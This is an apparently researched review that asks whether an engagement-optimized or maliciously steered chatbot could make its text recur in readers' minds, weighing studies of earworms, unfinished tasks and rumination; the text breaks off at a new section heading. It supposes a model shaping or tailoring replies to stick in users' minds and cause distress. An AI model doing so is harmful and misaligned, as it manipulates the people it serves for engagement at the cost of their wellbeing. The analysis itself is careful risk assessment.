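# Could Optimized AI Outputs Cause Compulsive Rumination or Intrusive Thoughts?

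## The claim and the kinds of thought it concerns

Recurring thoughts are thoughts, images or tunes that come back involuntarily. Nearly everyone has them, such as a song that keeps playing in the head after the radio goes off or a remark from a meeting that comes back at night. Severe forms occur in depression, anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and much of the research comes from clinical psychology. Psychologists can also deliberately induce some recurring thoughts, which raises the question of whether an AI system could too.

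Suppose a sentence from a chatbot's reply comes back to someone over dinner, again in bed, and once more on the train the next morning. A single case would be unremarkable, since novels and quarrels do the same. The harder question is whether a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, could reliably produce text that has this effect on most readers, and badly enough to hurt them. A company might train its model for engagement, meaning measured use of the product such as messages sent or return visits, and the training might happen to favour text that stays on people's minds. Or someone who means harm might steer a model that way. No direct demonstration of either has come to light, so the case has to rest on what psychologists know about each kind of recurring thought and what engineers know about training.

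### The kinds of recurring thought

An earworm, which researchers call involuntary musical imagery, is a fragment of music that repeats in the mind without intention. *Involuntary musical imagery as a component of ordinary music cognition* (Liikkanen and Jakubowski, 2020) reviewed 33 publications and concluded that people mostly describe the experience as pleasant or neutral. It becomes unpleasant when the person dislikes the song or the fragment repeats too often.

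People also have recurring thoughts about unfinished tasks, such as an email left half-written when the phone rang. In *Neuropsychological Mechanisms of Intrusive Thinking*, Visser, Anderson and colleagues list unfinished tasks among the drivers of recurring thoughts in healthy people, along with uncertainty (did I lock the door?) and facts that clash with a person's self-image. They connect unfinished tasks with the Zeigarnik effect, the claimed tendency to remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. But evidence that people remember interrupted tasks better is not necessarily evidence that thoughts about those tasks return unbidden.

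Rumination is repetitive thinking about one's distress, failures or past events, usually without reaching a solution, such as replaying last week's job interview and asking why one always freezes. Worry is about bad things that may happen, such as a rent increase next spring. The two may differ only in subject matter. Ehring, Zetsche and colleagues (2011), in *The Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire (PTQ)*, noted that direct comparisons had found very few differences between the two processes, none of them yet replicated. They proposed a definition that doesn't depend on content, in which the thinking is repetitive, at least partly intrusive, and hard to disengage from. People with no disorder evidently do a good deal of this thinking too, averaging 28 points on the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 60, compared with 38 for patients with depression.

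Researchers who study the effects of stress on the body group rumination and worry together as perseverative cognition, which means prolonged thinking about a past or feared stressor. Williams, Feeling and colleagues (2017), in *Resting Heart Rate Variability, Facets of Rumination and Trait Anxiety*, distinguish brooding, or wallowing in past troubles, from reflection, which is analytical. They found reflection to be roughly neutral for anxiety, so a text that keeps people thinking for days has not necessarily harmed them.

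An intrusive thought is an unwanted thought, image or urge that breaks into awareness and interrupts what one is doing. Clark and Rhyno (2005), in *Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts in Nonclinical Individuals*, stress that it is a discrete event, not a chain of thinking. Clark describes a morning run with friends when, in good spirits, he crossed a bridge with a low guardrail and felt a sudden, intense urge to leap over it. The urge stopped when he left the bridge and did not return on a second bridge with a higher rail. Visser and colleagues would widen the term to include welcome interruptions, but the narrower sense is more useful for a question about harm.

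Clinicians call an intrusive thought an obsession when it keeps returning and causes marked distress. One example is a fear of contamination that comes back minutes after a person has washed. Citing the American psychiatric manual, the medical reference work StatPearls adds that the person tries to suppress the thought or cancel it with another thought or action.

That other thought or action is a compulsion. In everyday speech a compulsive thought is one that will not stop, but clinicians reserve the word for acts that a person feels driven to perform, including purely mental ones. *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists silent praying and silently repeating words alongside handwashing. In the clinical sense, "compulsive rumination" therefore means thinking that a person feels driven to do, like going over a conversation for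 the tenth time to make certain that nothing in it gave offence. It may bring brief relief but brings no pleasure. Most rumination is not driven in this way. But the distinction suggests a second way in which a chatbot's text could do damage, because a sentence that merely leaves a doubt behind might be enough if the reader then keeps going over it.

The table compares the kinds on four dimensions. The entries describe typical cases, and individual episodes vary a great deal.

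| Kind | Wanted? | Pleasant or distressing? | Brief or lasting? | Easy to dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earworm | Uninvited, seldom unwelcome | Mostly pleasant or neutral | Short runs that may recur for hours | People seldom want it gone |
| Unfinished task | Uninvited, sometimes useful | Depends on the task | Tends to recur until the task is done | Hard while the task stays open |
| Rumination | Partly intrusive | Distressing, except in its reflective form | Long chains of thought | Hard |
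| Worry | More voluntary than an obsession | Distressing | Long chains of thought | Harder than an obsession |
| Intrusive thought | Unwanted | Unpleasant | Brief and discrete | Hard while the cue is present |
| Obsession | Unwanted, often repugnant to the person | Markedly distressing | Brief each time, persistent overall | It returns in spite of resistance |

The entry for worry comes from a 1994 study by Wells and Morrison, which *A Comparison of Autogenous Reactive Obsessions* (2015) recounts. In that study, worry was more verbal and more realistic than obsessions, lasted longer, distracted people more and was harder to dismiss.

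The kinds of thought also reinforce one another. *Toward a Better Understanding of Who Is Likely to Be Susceptible* (Wahl, Kollárik and colleagues, 2024) describes how an obsessive thought typically sets off rumination in people with OCD about why they had it. In the experiment it reanalysed, 145 patients brought their most distressing obsession to mind, then spent eight minutes either ruminating or thinking about neutral images. Distress fell overall, but less among those who had ruminated.

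### Four things that are easy to confuse with a recurring thought

Memorability is how likely people are to remember or recognize an item later. A person may recognize a photograph at once after a month without having thought of it in between. Persuasion changes what someone believes or does. It can succeed without the message coming back to mind, and a jingle can replay in someone's head for a week without persuading them to buy anything. Memorability and persuasion are both easier to measure than recurrence, so it is tempting to draw conclusions about recurrence from results about them.

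Compulsive app use is a behaviour. Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, send messages that keep users engaged when they try to leave. Whether anything from the app comes back to mind after they put the phone away is a separate question.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against the evidence. According to StatPearls, people with obsessions usually keep their insight, meaning they can see that the thought is irrational but still feel powerless to control it. They also recognize the thought as their own, whereas Clark and Rhyno note that people in psychotic states may attribute an intrusive thought to an outside source. A chatbot that persuades someone of a false belief has caused a serious problem, but a different one from obsession.

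### How researchers measure recurring thoughts

Researchers can't observe a recurring thought directly, so they rely on what people report, and the answers vary with how they ask. In a retrospective survey, people sum up their experience from memory. In a diary study, they write down each episode over a week or so. In experience sampling, researchers interrupt them several times a day to ask what they are thinking at that moment.

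Beaty, Burgin and colleagues (2013), in *Music to the inner ears*, used the first and last of these and got very different results. They asked 190 students what share of a day they had music in their heads, and the average answer was about 60%. Then an automated system phoned a separate group of students ten times a day for a week. The 98 students in the analysis supplied 4,403 reports, and they had music in their heads at only 17% of the sampled moments.

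The comparison is imperfect. The groups consisted of different people, both studies counted all musical imagery and not only earworms, and the phone survey skipped the question whenever real music was playing. Still, these problems don't look large enough to explain the gap. Liikkanen and Jakubowski cite an earlier sampling study in which only 3% of reports combined hearing music with imagining it, so the phone survey probably missed little imagery by skipping those moments. About a quarter of the students recruited for the phone survey were studying music, and they had more imagery than the others, which should have raised the 17%. More likely, people remember the moments with music and forget the many without it. Sampling results also vary, since another study of this type, by Floridou and Müllensiefen, found 47%.

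Estimates of duration differ even more. When participants in a laboratory held down the space bar for as long as a tune was playing in their heads, the average episode lasted under ten seconds. Typical durations in diary studies were 8, 27 and 36 minutes, and in one survey the most common answer was a few hours. Part of the disagreement must be over whether an episode is one run of the tune or the whole period over which it keeps returning. A report that a chatbot's reply "stuck for days" needs the same clarification.

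Unprompted complaints have their own bias. Liikkanen and Jakubowski describe an analysis of Twitter posts that found people wrote more negatively about earworms than about other subjects, although people in surveys and diaries mostly like them. People are more likely to post about a tune when it annoys them. The same is probably true of stories about chatbots.

Which people appear vulnerable can depend on the study method. In the survey by Beaty and colleagues, students who scored high on neuroticism, a disposition to negative emotion, more often said that songs got stuck in their heads. In the phone study, such students had more musical imagery but were no more likely than others to want it to stop.

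Researchers have begun to measure thoughts other than tunes by asking people to rate their thoughts in the moment. *State-dependent reactivity of anterior cingulate cortex neurochemistry and downstream autonomic arousal* had participants rate, on 100-point scales, how much their thoughts distracted them, repeated, came to mind uninvited and left them stuck. These scales are not specific to one kind of content, so they would suit a thought that began with a chatbot as well as any other.

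### The argument in five premises

The claim that a model could do this reliably and harmfully breaks down into five premises.

1. Exposure to chosen content can make a thought return in most people. For tunes this is close to settled, since most published attempts at induction have succeeded with more than half of the listeners. For sentences and ideas it is much less clear.
2. The content decides this more than the person's history does.
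3. The thought lasts long enough, and resists dismissal strongly enough, to do harm.
4. An optimizer, meaning any process that adjusts a model so as to raise some score, can get a signal of the effect and improve on it. A company can count messages and return visits, but it has no direct record of what crosses a user's mind at dinner.
5. Training for engagement would lead there without anyone aiming for it, or a malicious user could aim for it.

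The second premise looks the weakest at first. In *Development and validation of the Sensitivity to Intrusiveness Questionnaire*, Akerman-Nathan, Huppert and Kalanthroff (2026) argue that the distress of intrusive thoughts depends more on the person than on what the thoughts are about. They point to tinnitus, a ringing in the ears that people often find intrusive and aversive even though it has no content. Their questionnaire, which they tested on 615 people, measures how readily someone finds thoughts of any sort distressing and hard to control. The results show that people differ, but the questionnaire leaves out content by design, so it cannot show whether the person or the content matters more. It also concerns how distressing a thought is, whereas the premise concerns whether the thought comes back.

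Negishi and Sekiguchi (2020) come closer to that in *Individual traits that influence the frequency and emotional characteristics*. They prompted 101 students six times a day for a week, and students with a stronger tendency to obsessive thoughts reported more earworms. This too counts against the premise, but the students heard whatever music they happened to encounter that week, so the correlation is weak evidence about what carefully chosen content could do.

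A model could also overcome this by fitting the content to the reader, since a chatbot that has talked with someone for months may have much of that person's history in its records. This is conjecture for now, but the claim might hold for text tailored to each reader even if it fails for one fixed text shown to everybody. "Content or person" would then be a poor way to frame the choice.

### A weak, a middle and a strong version

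Stronger versions of the claim need more of the argument to hold. The versions below differ in the share of people affected, how long the effect lasts, and how much harm it does. The cut-offs are conventions, meant to make disagreement easier to locate.

The weak version of the claim is that a model can produce something that comes back to most readers a few times within a day and at worst annoys them. This version requires only the first premise, and a catchy jingle would satisfy it.

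In the middle version of the claim, a model's output can make an unwelcome thought return over several days in a minority of readers, say one in twenty, and disrupt their sleep or concentration. People already prone to worry, rumination or obsessions would probably make up most of that minority, so this version could be true even if personal history matters more than content. It would still be a serious finding, because one in twenty among a million users is 50,000 people.

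In the strong version of the claim, the thought returns for weeks in most readers, whatever their history, and causes distress or lost time on the scale of a clinical disorder. For comparison, people with OCD generally spend more than an hour a day on their obsessions or compulsions, according to NIMH. This version requires every premise to hold, though either half of the fifth is enough, and the effect would have to appear in a randomly chosen reader with no history of anxiety or depression.

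## How earworms are induced and how long they last

Earworms are the best evidence that one person can deliberately cause a recurring thought in another. Psychologists have induced them many times, in laboratories and over the internet, with songs they chose, and some tracked the tune for days afterwards. Their results give fairly good figures for the first premise, that chosen content can make a thought return in most people. They are also relevant to the second premise, that the content matters more than the person.

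### A typical experiment

To induce earworms, researchers play participants a song once or twice, often asking them to rate it. After the music stops, participants spend about five minutes on an unrelated task, such as a maze or anagrams. They then answer a questionnaire about what went through their minds during the task, and the researchers count how many had the song in their heads. Liikkanen and Jakubowski found eight publications, from eight research groups, that used variants of this procedure. The share of participants who had the song in their heads ranged from 36% to 100%, with a median above 60%.

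Both ends of that range come from unusual designs. *The Literary and Recent Scientific History of the Earworm* (Beaman, 2018) describes the experiments that produced the 100% figure. Beaman and two colleagues played people a song and then asked them not to think about it for three minutes. Trying to suppress a thought tends to bring it to mind, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when nobody mentions the song again. The 36% comes from Byron and Fowles, who questioned people roughly every two hours for three days. The rate in their study started at 80%. Most of the other results lie between 50% and 94%.

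People have music in their heads for a good part of the day, so a familiar song might come up without any experiment. Byron and Fowles therefore used two tracks that their 36 participants had never heard before. They played each track either two or six times, and the tracks played six times came back much more often, which is strong evidence that the exposure itself causes the earworm.

Participants might also report the song because they guess that the experimenter wants them to. Floridou, Williamson and Stewart checked for this in a study of 200 people. They compared direct questions about music with questions about any thoughts and images, which hid the study's purpose. Similar percentages of people reported earworms with both methods.

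All these figures still depend on self-report. Brain imaging may eventually provide an independent check. *Unraveling the Brain Mechanisms of Earworms* (Muntaner Marce and Mas Herrero, 2026), a conference abstract, reports more activity in part of the right hemisphere's hearing system during earworms. That system also became more closely coupled with the precuneus, part of a network active during mind-wandering. These findings are still far from a way to detect whether a particular person has a particular song in their head.

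Publication bias is a bigger worry. Liikkanen and Jakubowski believe, from their experience in the field, that researchers have made many attempts to induce earworms and left the failures unreported. Nobody knows how many failures there were. The typical success rate is therefore probably somewhat lower than the published median, though it would take a lot of unreported failures to turn a result like 80% or 94% into a rare event.

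### How quickly the tune fades

Moeck, Hyman and Takarangi (2018), in *Understanding the overlap between positive and negative involuntary cognitions using instrumental earworms*, played film music to 143 people in a laboratory. There, 94% had an earworm, and 62% had the tune in their heads at some point over the next eight hours. The share who had it at any one moment in those hours must have been smaller, and it fell as the day went on.

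Byron and Fowles found that the initial rate of 80% declined exponentially over three days, meaning that it fell by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. If the rate hypothetically halved every six hours, it would fall to 40% after six hours, 20% after twelve and 5% after a day. In any exponential decline, most of the effect comes near the beginning.

By contrast, Floridou, Williamson and Emerson found a repeating tune in 58% of reports five minutes after exposure and in 50% the next day. Differences in method may explain much of the gap. Someone who looks back the next day can count any episode since the session, whereas someone who answers a prompt every two hours reports only recent ones. Both findings could be true of the same people if the tune returns a few times during the day but is absent for most of it.

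In Moeck and colleagues' space-bar experiment, the episodes added up to an average of 44 seconds in a five-minute period, or about 15% of the time. Since single episodes averaged less than ten seconds, the tune must have come back roughly five times. For most people, then, an induced earworm is a series of short interruptions, even soon after they have heard the music.

*Earworms (stuck song syndrome)* (Beaman and Williams, 2010) reports a diary study of earworms outside the laboratory, in which the same tune did not often recur and very rarely lasted more than a day. However, something in a person's surroundings can bring a tune back much later. In a survey of 604 earworm accounts, one participant described a song that returned on every drive along the same road in Blackpool. Across three studies, people could name a trigger for between 56% and 72% of their earworms, but nobody has checked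 whether those triggers were correct.

On these figures, earworms easily meet the weak version of the claim, in which something comes back to most readers a few times within a day. They don't meet the middle version, in which an unwelcome thought returns over several days, and no effect in the induction studies lasted close to the weeks that the strong version requires. But no experimenter was trying to make the effect last. A typical study exposed people once, whereas a radio station, or a chatbot that someone opens every evening, can repeat the exposure each day.

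### How much the tune itself decides

Some songs seem catchier than others. Jakubowski, Finkel and colleagues (2016), in *Dissecting an earworm*, tested whether melody explains why. They picked 100 pop songs that at least three of 3,000 respondents to an online survey had named as earworms. They paired each with a song that nobody had named but that was similar in artist, genre, chart success and date. They used software to compute 82 features of each melody, such as its pitch range and how often it repeats a motif, and added tempo as the 83rd. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell the two groups of songs apart.

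Only three features were informative enough to keep in the classifier. Earworm tunes had a more common overall contour, the pattern of rising and falling pitches. For example, many pop melodies climb and then descend in an arch. The steepness of the melody between its turning points was less common, often because of large leaps. Earworm tunes were also faster, averaging 124 beats per minute against 116 for the other songs. With these three features, the classifier sorted 62.5% of the songs correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, according to a draft of *Dissecting an earworm*.

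The classifier got 125 of the 200 songs right, compared with the 100 expected by chance, which is a real but weak effect. The 62.5% accuracy is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the three features using all 200 songs and then tested the classifier by leaving out one song at a time. Each test song had therefore already influenced the choice of features.

The figure also depends on a sample in which half the songs were earworms. If only one song in fifty were an earworm by the survey's standard, and the classifier mislabeled earworms and other songs at the same rate, a producer who used melody alone and kept only the songs the classifier labeled as earworms would raise the share of earworms only from 2% to a little over 3%.

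Tempo may not affect whether music becomes an earworm. In *The Idiosyncrasy of Involuntary Musical Imagery Repetition (IMIR) Experiences*, Liptak, Omigie and Floridou varied the tempo of music in an experiment with 80 people and found that it did not predict whether the music came back. They also surveyed 263 people, whose earworms resembled the music they usually listened to in tempo and in whether it had lyrics. People who listen to a lot of fast music may simply have more fast earworms.

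How people encounter a song has larger effects. In an experiment by Hyman and colleagues, songs that the students already knew well came back in 55% of cases, compared with 17% for unfamiliar songs. Three research groups have reported that when participants heard several songs in a row, the last was the most likely to return. Liikkanen found that the same song became an earworm for 9% or 51% of people, depending on which other songs he presented with it. A difference that large is hard to explain if stickiness is a fixed property of a tune.

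The role of familiarity is unsettled, though. Moeck and colleagues found no difference between more and less familiar film music, and they suspect that the familiar songs in earlier studies were also catchier. Byron and Fowles's comparison of two plays with six avoids this problem because the tracks were equally new to everyone. It therefore seems safer to attribute earworms to repetition than to familiarity.

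People also rarely get the same earworms in everyday life. The 3,000 survey participants named 1,558 different songs that had been in the British charts, and 1,144 of those came up only once. The most frequent, Lady Gaga's "Bad Romance", came up 33 times, or about once for every hundred people. In the induction studies, one song sticks with most participants, but they all hear the same music, while people at home hear different music. Both results make sense if earworms depend mostly on recent and repeated exposure and a little on the melody.

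The design of the content has a small effect, at least for melody, which counts against the second premise. But exposure has a large effect, and an outside party can control it, which supports the premise.

Hyman and colleagues also found that songs stopped halfway did not return to mind more often than complete ones. The Zeigarnik effect, the tendency of unfinished things to stay on the mind, would suggest that they should. If interruption had worked, it might have worked on any kind of content. A song was more likely to return later if it had come to mind soon after people heard it.

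Hearing part of a song can still make people immediately continue it in their minds. In the experiment reported in *Mary Had a Little*, participants learned four new songs whose lyrics were the numbers from one to ten. They then heard the opening of each song and were told not to sing the rest in their minds, but one-third of them did. This happened within seconds of the cue, so it doesn't conflict with Hyman's result, which concerned songs that came back later.

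### Which people are affected, and how much they mind

Almost everyone gets earworms. In a Finnish internet survey of 11,910 people, 92% had one at least every week. When an induction works on 94% of participants, personality can have little effect on who gets the earworm. It seems to matter more for what happens after the earworm starts.

Müllensiefen and colleagues gave 1,536 people a questionnaire on obsessive-compulsive traits, which are milder forms of the habits and worries found in OCD. People with more of these traits reported more frequent earworms and found them more disturbing. The traits were also linked to longer and more unpleasant earworms, but only indirectly, through how disturbing people found them. In a study of 127 British students, those who scored high on schizotypy, a tendency towards odd beliefs and perceptions, worried more about their earworms and had more trouble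 dismissing them. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.39, so each accounted for at most about 15% of the differences between people.

The link with obsessive traits may have a fairly harmless explanation. PsyPost's *Earworms may reflect your brain's tendency for habits, study suggests* describes a study by Chris Dodds, who found that earworms are associated with many kinds of habitual behaviour. He suggests that earworms and obsessive-compulsive symptoms both draw on the brain's systems for habit. If so, a person with many earworms may be no closer to a disorder than one who always takes the same route to work. His data, like those of Müllensiefen and colleagues, are self-reports, and they describe everyday earworms rather than ones induced in an experiment.

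In Moeck and colleagues' experiment, musicians' earworm episodes lasted 71% longer than other people's. Gambini (2025) reports in *Study finds better pitch means more vivid earworms* that more accurate singers have more vivid earworms. A few people report having had music in their heads at every waking moment for as long as they can remember. Beaman doubts whether these are earworms, since the tune keeps changing and the condition appears to be lifelong.

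Most people find their earworms pleasant or neutral, and participants in one diary study said that 66% of episodes did not interfere with what they were doing. This may be largely because people mostly hear music they like. Moeck and colleagues used both positive and negative film music, and found that the two returned about equally often. Participants found the negative music more distressing when it returned, but thought it returned less often than the positive music. For the question of harm, this may be the most important result in the earworm literature, because if it holds for other content, someone could choose distressing material without making it return less often. However, film music in a laboratory is fairly mild, so the study is weak evidence of how people would react to something truly upsetting.

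### What shortens an earworm

Chewing gum can reduce earworms, at least for a few minutes. Beaman and his colleagues asked people not to think of a song they had just heard and to press a key whenever it came to mind, which happened about nine times in three minutes. In a later experiment, participants pressed one key if they only thought of the song and another if they heard it in their heads. About three-quarters of the reports were of hearing it. Those who chewed gum vigorously had fewer earworms than those who did nothing or tapped a finger, so simple distraction does not fully explain the effect.

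Chewing gum probably reduces earworms because it interferes with the silent speech movements people use to keep a tune going, which are the same ones they use to rehearse a telephone number. Beaman repeated the result with 88 more people. Nobody has yet shown that gum works in daily life or on an earworm that has already lasted for hours.

Other tasks that occupy the inner voice may work in a similar way. In Hyman and colleagues' experiments, 75% of people had an earworm while working on a visual maze, but fewer than 40% did while solving anagrams. The effort a task takes also matters, but the evidence is mixed on whether more effort brings more earworms or fewer. When Floridou and colleagues had people count dots, the share with earworms fell from 33% in the easiest version to 20% in the hardest. But Hyman and colleagues found more earworms during the harder version of a task. Beaman suggests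 that the mind wanders both when a task is too easy to hold attention and when it is too hard to follow.

Trying to get rid of an earworm may make it last longer. In Beaman and Williams's diary study, earworms lasted longer when people tried to displace them with another song or a different activity than when they did nothing. But the study was observational, and people probably try hardest to get rid of the most stubborn tunes. Most people in a larger survey said they usually leave an earworm alone, which is reasonable advice on the present evidence.

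### What carries over from music to text

Beaman argues that earworms are ordinary memories that a cue brings to mind, and that they loop because a tune unfolds in time and people sometimes rehearse it or keep checking whether it has gone. If he is right, a sentence from a chatbot should, like an earworm, come back more often when the reader has seen it recently and repeatedly, when something in the surroundings is a reminder of it, and when the reader is doing something undemanding. It should also fade quickly unless something renews it.

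Words can also get stuck without music, but this happens to fewer people. *Earworms in the Amusic Mind?* (Tillmann, Fornoni and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 99 people with normal musical hearing and 41 with congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving and remembering music. Of the 99 people with normal hearing for music, 98 had musical earworms and 31 had verbal ones, in which a word or sentence repeats. Of the 41 with amusia, 38 had musical earworms and 22 had verbal ones. People who often had one kind tended to have the other often too, which suggests a partly shared mechanism. The survey covered earworms from everyday life, so it doesn't show how many people would get a verbal earworm if someone tried to induce one.

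Text can start a musical earworm. In Liikkanen's two online experiments, participants heard nothing, but filled in missing words in the lyrics of familiar songs and then completed a form. Earworms occurred in 68% of participants in one experiment and 50% in the other. A chatbot that quotes a line from a well-known hit could presumably have the same effect, which would be enough for the weak version of the claim. The reader has to know the tune already, though, because the text only triggers a memory built over years of listening. Beaman adds that few everyday earworms seem to begin with reading lyrics.

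Verse is an intermediate case. In an 1876 comic story by Mark Twain, the narrator reads a jingling rhyme and cannot get it out of his head for days, which ruins his work and his sleep. Beaman points out that the rhyme has no melody, so its metre must be what makes it stick. The story is fiction, and its earworm lasts far longer than any the diary studies recorded, but Twain's readers presumably recognized the experience.

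Spoken phrases can also begin to sound like singing when people hear the same recording over and over. In *Rapid Learning and Long-Term Memory in the Speech-to-Song Illusion* (2024), participants heard eight phrases eight times each. When they heard the phrases again a week later, they rated them as more song-like than new phrases. Some effect of the repetition had therefore lasted a week, although the experiment does not show that anyone thought of the phrases in between.

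Ordinary prose lacks some of what makes a tune stick. The New Daily's *Can't shake that tune?* (2023) describes a review by Emery Schubert which concluded that a piece of music must contain repetition to become an earworm, and few paragraphs repeat lines the way a chorus does. People also reproduce music with surprising accuracy. Nearly half of the earworms in a small study by Evans, Gaeta and Davidenko matched the original recording's pitch exactly, according to PsyPost's *Surprising precision*. Readers of prose tend to remember the gist rather than the wording, so whatever returns is more likely to be an idea than a loop of sound. Chewing gum would probably do little to stop it.

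The text most likely to behave like an earworm is therefore a short phrase with a strong rhythm that the reader meets repeatedly, such as a catchphrase that a chatbot used in every conversation for a month. A long, carefully tailored reply that someone reads once has little in common with the music in these experiments.

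## Unfinished tasks and unanswered questions

A chatbot's reply might stay on someone's mind even without rhythm if it stops short of an answer or leaves the reader with something still to do. Many people believe that we keep thinking about unfinished business until we deal with it. The belief goes back to two experiments from the 1920s, only one of which has held up well.

### Lewin's theory and its first tests

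Both experiments tested the psychologist Kurt Lewin's idea that forming an intention creates an inner tension, which lasts until the person carries the intention out. Someone who means to post a letter, for example, begins to notice postboxes, and stops noticing them after posting it. Lewin called this state a quasi-need, because it drives behaviour much as a need does. If something interrupts the person halfway, the tension should remain, so people should remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones and go back to them when they can.

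Bluma Zeigarnik tested the prediction about memory in 1927. In her main experiment, 32 people worked through about twenty short tasks, such as winding thread, multiplying numbers and drawing. According to Simply Psychology, an educational website, she let them finish about half the tasks and interrupted the rest when the participants were most absorbed, then put the materials out of sight. Later she asked them, without warning, what they had worked on. By her calculation, they recalled 1.9 times as many interrupted tasks as completed ones.

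Maria Ovsiankina tested the prediction about behaviour a year later. Weigelt and Syrek (2017) recount in *Ovsiankina's Great Relief* how she interrupted people and moved them on to the next task. Her participants went back to the unfinished task whenever they got the chance, even when it was against the rules and even when they had disliked the task at first. Some waited until she seemed to look away. Of her 28 participants, 91% resumed the interrupted task.

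### Do people remember unfinished tasks better?

On average, people don't recall interrupted tasks better than completed ones. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools results from 59 publications on how well people remember interrupted tasks or whether they resume them. In the 37 publications after Zeigarnik's that allowed the comparison, participants recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one. The same calculation gives 1.61 for Zeigarnik's own data, below the 1.90 she reported.

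The gap between 1.61 and 1.90 comes from how Zeigarnik averaged. She calculated the ratio of interrupted to completed tasks each person recalled, then took the mean of those ratios. Suppose Anna recalls six interrupted tasks and three completed ones, a ratio of 2, while Ben recalls three interrupted and six completed, a ratio of 0.5. Together they recalled nine of each kind, so interruption gave no advantage, but the mean of their ratios is 1.25, which looks like a 25% advantage. This happens because a ratio has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. If Anna had recalled six interrupted and one completed, and Ben the reverse, the mean would be about 3.1, and there would still be no advantage. Ghibellini and Meier avoid the problem by averaging the counts across people before dividing.

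The pooled figure relies heavily on one study of 624 students who took a multiple-choice test. They made up about a sixth of all the later participants and had a ratio of 0.81. Without them, the average is roughly 1.02, which is still close to no effect.

Eight publications, including Zeigarnik's, gave enough detail to calculate a standardized effect size, which was 0.15. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 56% of people remember more interrupted tasks than completed ones, compared with 50% if interruption made no difference. A company that wanted to make its text memorable would gain very little from this effect.

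Only one later study found a higher ratio than Zeigarnik's 1.61, and its participants were not left with unfinished tasks. In 1963 Alan Baddeley gave 28 military personnel a set of anagrams and showed them the solution to any they had not solved within a minute. They later recalled nearly twice as many solutions to the anagrams they had failed as to those they had solved. People may therefore remember an answer better when they are shown it after failing to solve a puzzle than when they work it out themselves.

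Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik found a much larger effect than her successors because her participants were in awe of professors and worked hard at the tasks, whereas people today are less deferential and more used to interruptions. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well, since the ratio was 0.88 when experimenters presented the tasks as a test of ability and 1.07 when they kept the atmosphere relaxed. The explanation could still be right for some people. In one 1953 study, the students with the strongest drive to achieve clearly remembered interrupted tasks better under pressure. But because the effect depends on both the setting and the person, it is weak support for a claim about most readers.

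### Do people go back to them?

The evidence for the Ovsiankina effect is better. In the 20 publications after Ovsiankina's own, participants resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, although individual studies ranged from 36% to 100%. Ghibellini and Meier describe this as well above a chance rate of 50%, but acknowledge that a baseline is difficult to compute.

The 50% baseline is arbitrary, because the chance that someone picks up a half-finished puzzle depends on what else there is to do. Almost anyone might pick it up in an otherwise empty room, but someone choosing at random among five equally attractive activities would pick it only one time in five. A fair comparison would need a second group who find the same half-finished puzzle but never started it. Without such a group, the 67% could reflect a strong urge to finish or just boredom.

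Some of the studies make it less likely that boredom is the whole explanation. In 1933 Wera Mahler offered her participants interesting alternatives, and they still resumed their unfinished tasks 78% of the time. In a 2020 study, 875 people playing an online game were interrupted by a message telling them to wait a minute because of a network problem. About 74% dismissed the message and went on playing. This experiment is the closest of these to everyday software use, but waiting is dull and the game was presumably fun, so some players would probably have dismissed the message even if they felt no urge to finish what they had started.

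The urge to resume an unfinished task also depends on why people are doing it. In one study, fewer people resumed a jigsaw puzzle when they knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part. In another, people were more inclined to resume a task when they would lose points for not finishing than when they would earn points for finishing.

### Unfinished work in the evening and at the weekend

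Neither effect is the same as thinking about a task without being prompted. Zeigarnik asked people what they remembered, and they might never have thought of the tasks again otherwise. Ovsiankina watched what people did, and they may have resumed a task without thinking about it beforehand, since seeing the half-finished drawing could be enough. A 1969 study suggests that people can resume a task they don't remember. Some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, went back to an interrupted puzzle they could not recall, although they had twenty minutes to fill and may have been bored.

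The closest evidence on unbidden thoughts comes from diary studies of workers. These studies distinguish affective rumination (recurring, unpleasant thoughts about work) from problem-solving pondering, which can be satisfying. They also measure detachment, or how well people manage not to think about work in their free time.

*Zeigarnik's sleepless nights*, by Syrek, Weigelt and colleagues, followed 59 employees over 12 weeks. Employees who ended the week with more unfinished tasks ruminated more over the weekend and slept worse. Unpleasant dwelling on work, rather than pondering how to solve problems, explained the poor sleep. In a 14-week study of 83 employees, Weigelt and Syrek found that people had more trouble detaching from work over the weekend when they had left more undone than usual on Friday. Making progress on those tasks during the weekend eased this, but weekend work was itself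 associated with less detachment.

Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek (2026) have since pooled the research in a meta-analysis, *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time*. Heise and Weigelt (2026), in *Unfinished Tasks and Rumination*, cite it for the finding that unfinished tasks are linked more closely to affective rumination than to pondering or detachment. Affective rumination is the most worrying of the three as a potential harm, but its link to unfinished tasks may still be weak.

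These studies can't show that the unfinished tasks caused the thoughts. A new manager or a failing project could leave someone with a backlog on Friday and also make them brood on Sunday. Comparing each person only with themselves rules out stable traits such as anxiousness, but not the effects of a bad week. In *Being Tired or Having Much Left Undone*, Weiher, Varol and Horz (2022) measured one possible confounder, tiredness. They collected 795 diary entries from 74 beginning teachers and found that tiredness and unfinished tasks in the afternoon separately predicted unpleasant thoughts about work that evening. Having more of these thoughts than usual did not predict less energy the next morning.

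*Unfinished Tasks and Unsettled Minds* (Derks, van Mierlo and Kühner, 2025) asked 86 employees each evening how much they had accomplished, how frustrating the day had been and how much they were thinking about work. Frustration fully accounted for the link between low accomplishment and rumination. Unfinished work might therefore bother people only when it frustrates them, but because they answered all the questions in one sitting, someone who was already brooding might have remembered the day as less productive and more frustrating than it was.

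Another limit is the kind of task left unfinished. These people had jobs, deadlines and colleagues waiting for them, and a report left undone on Friday has consequences on Monday. Few things a chatbot leaves unsaid have such consequences.

### Plans, and where a break falls

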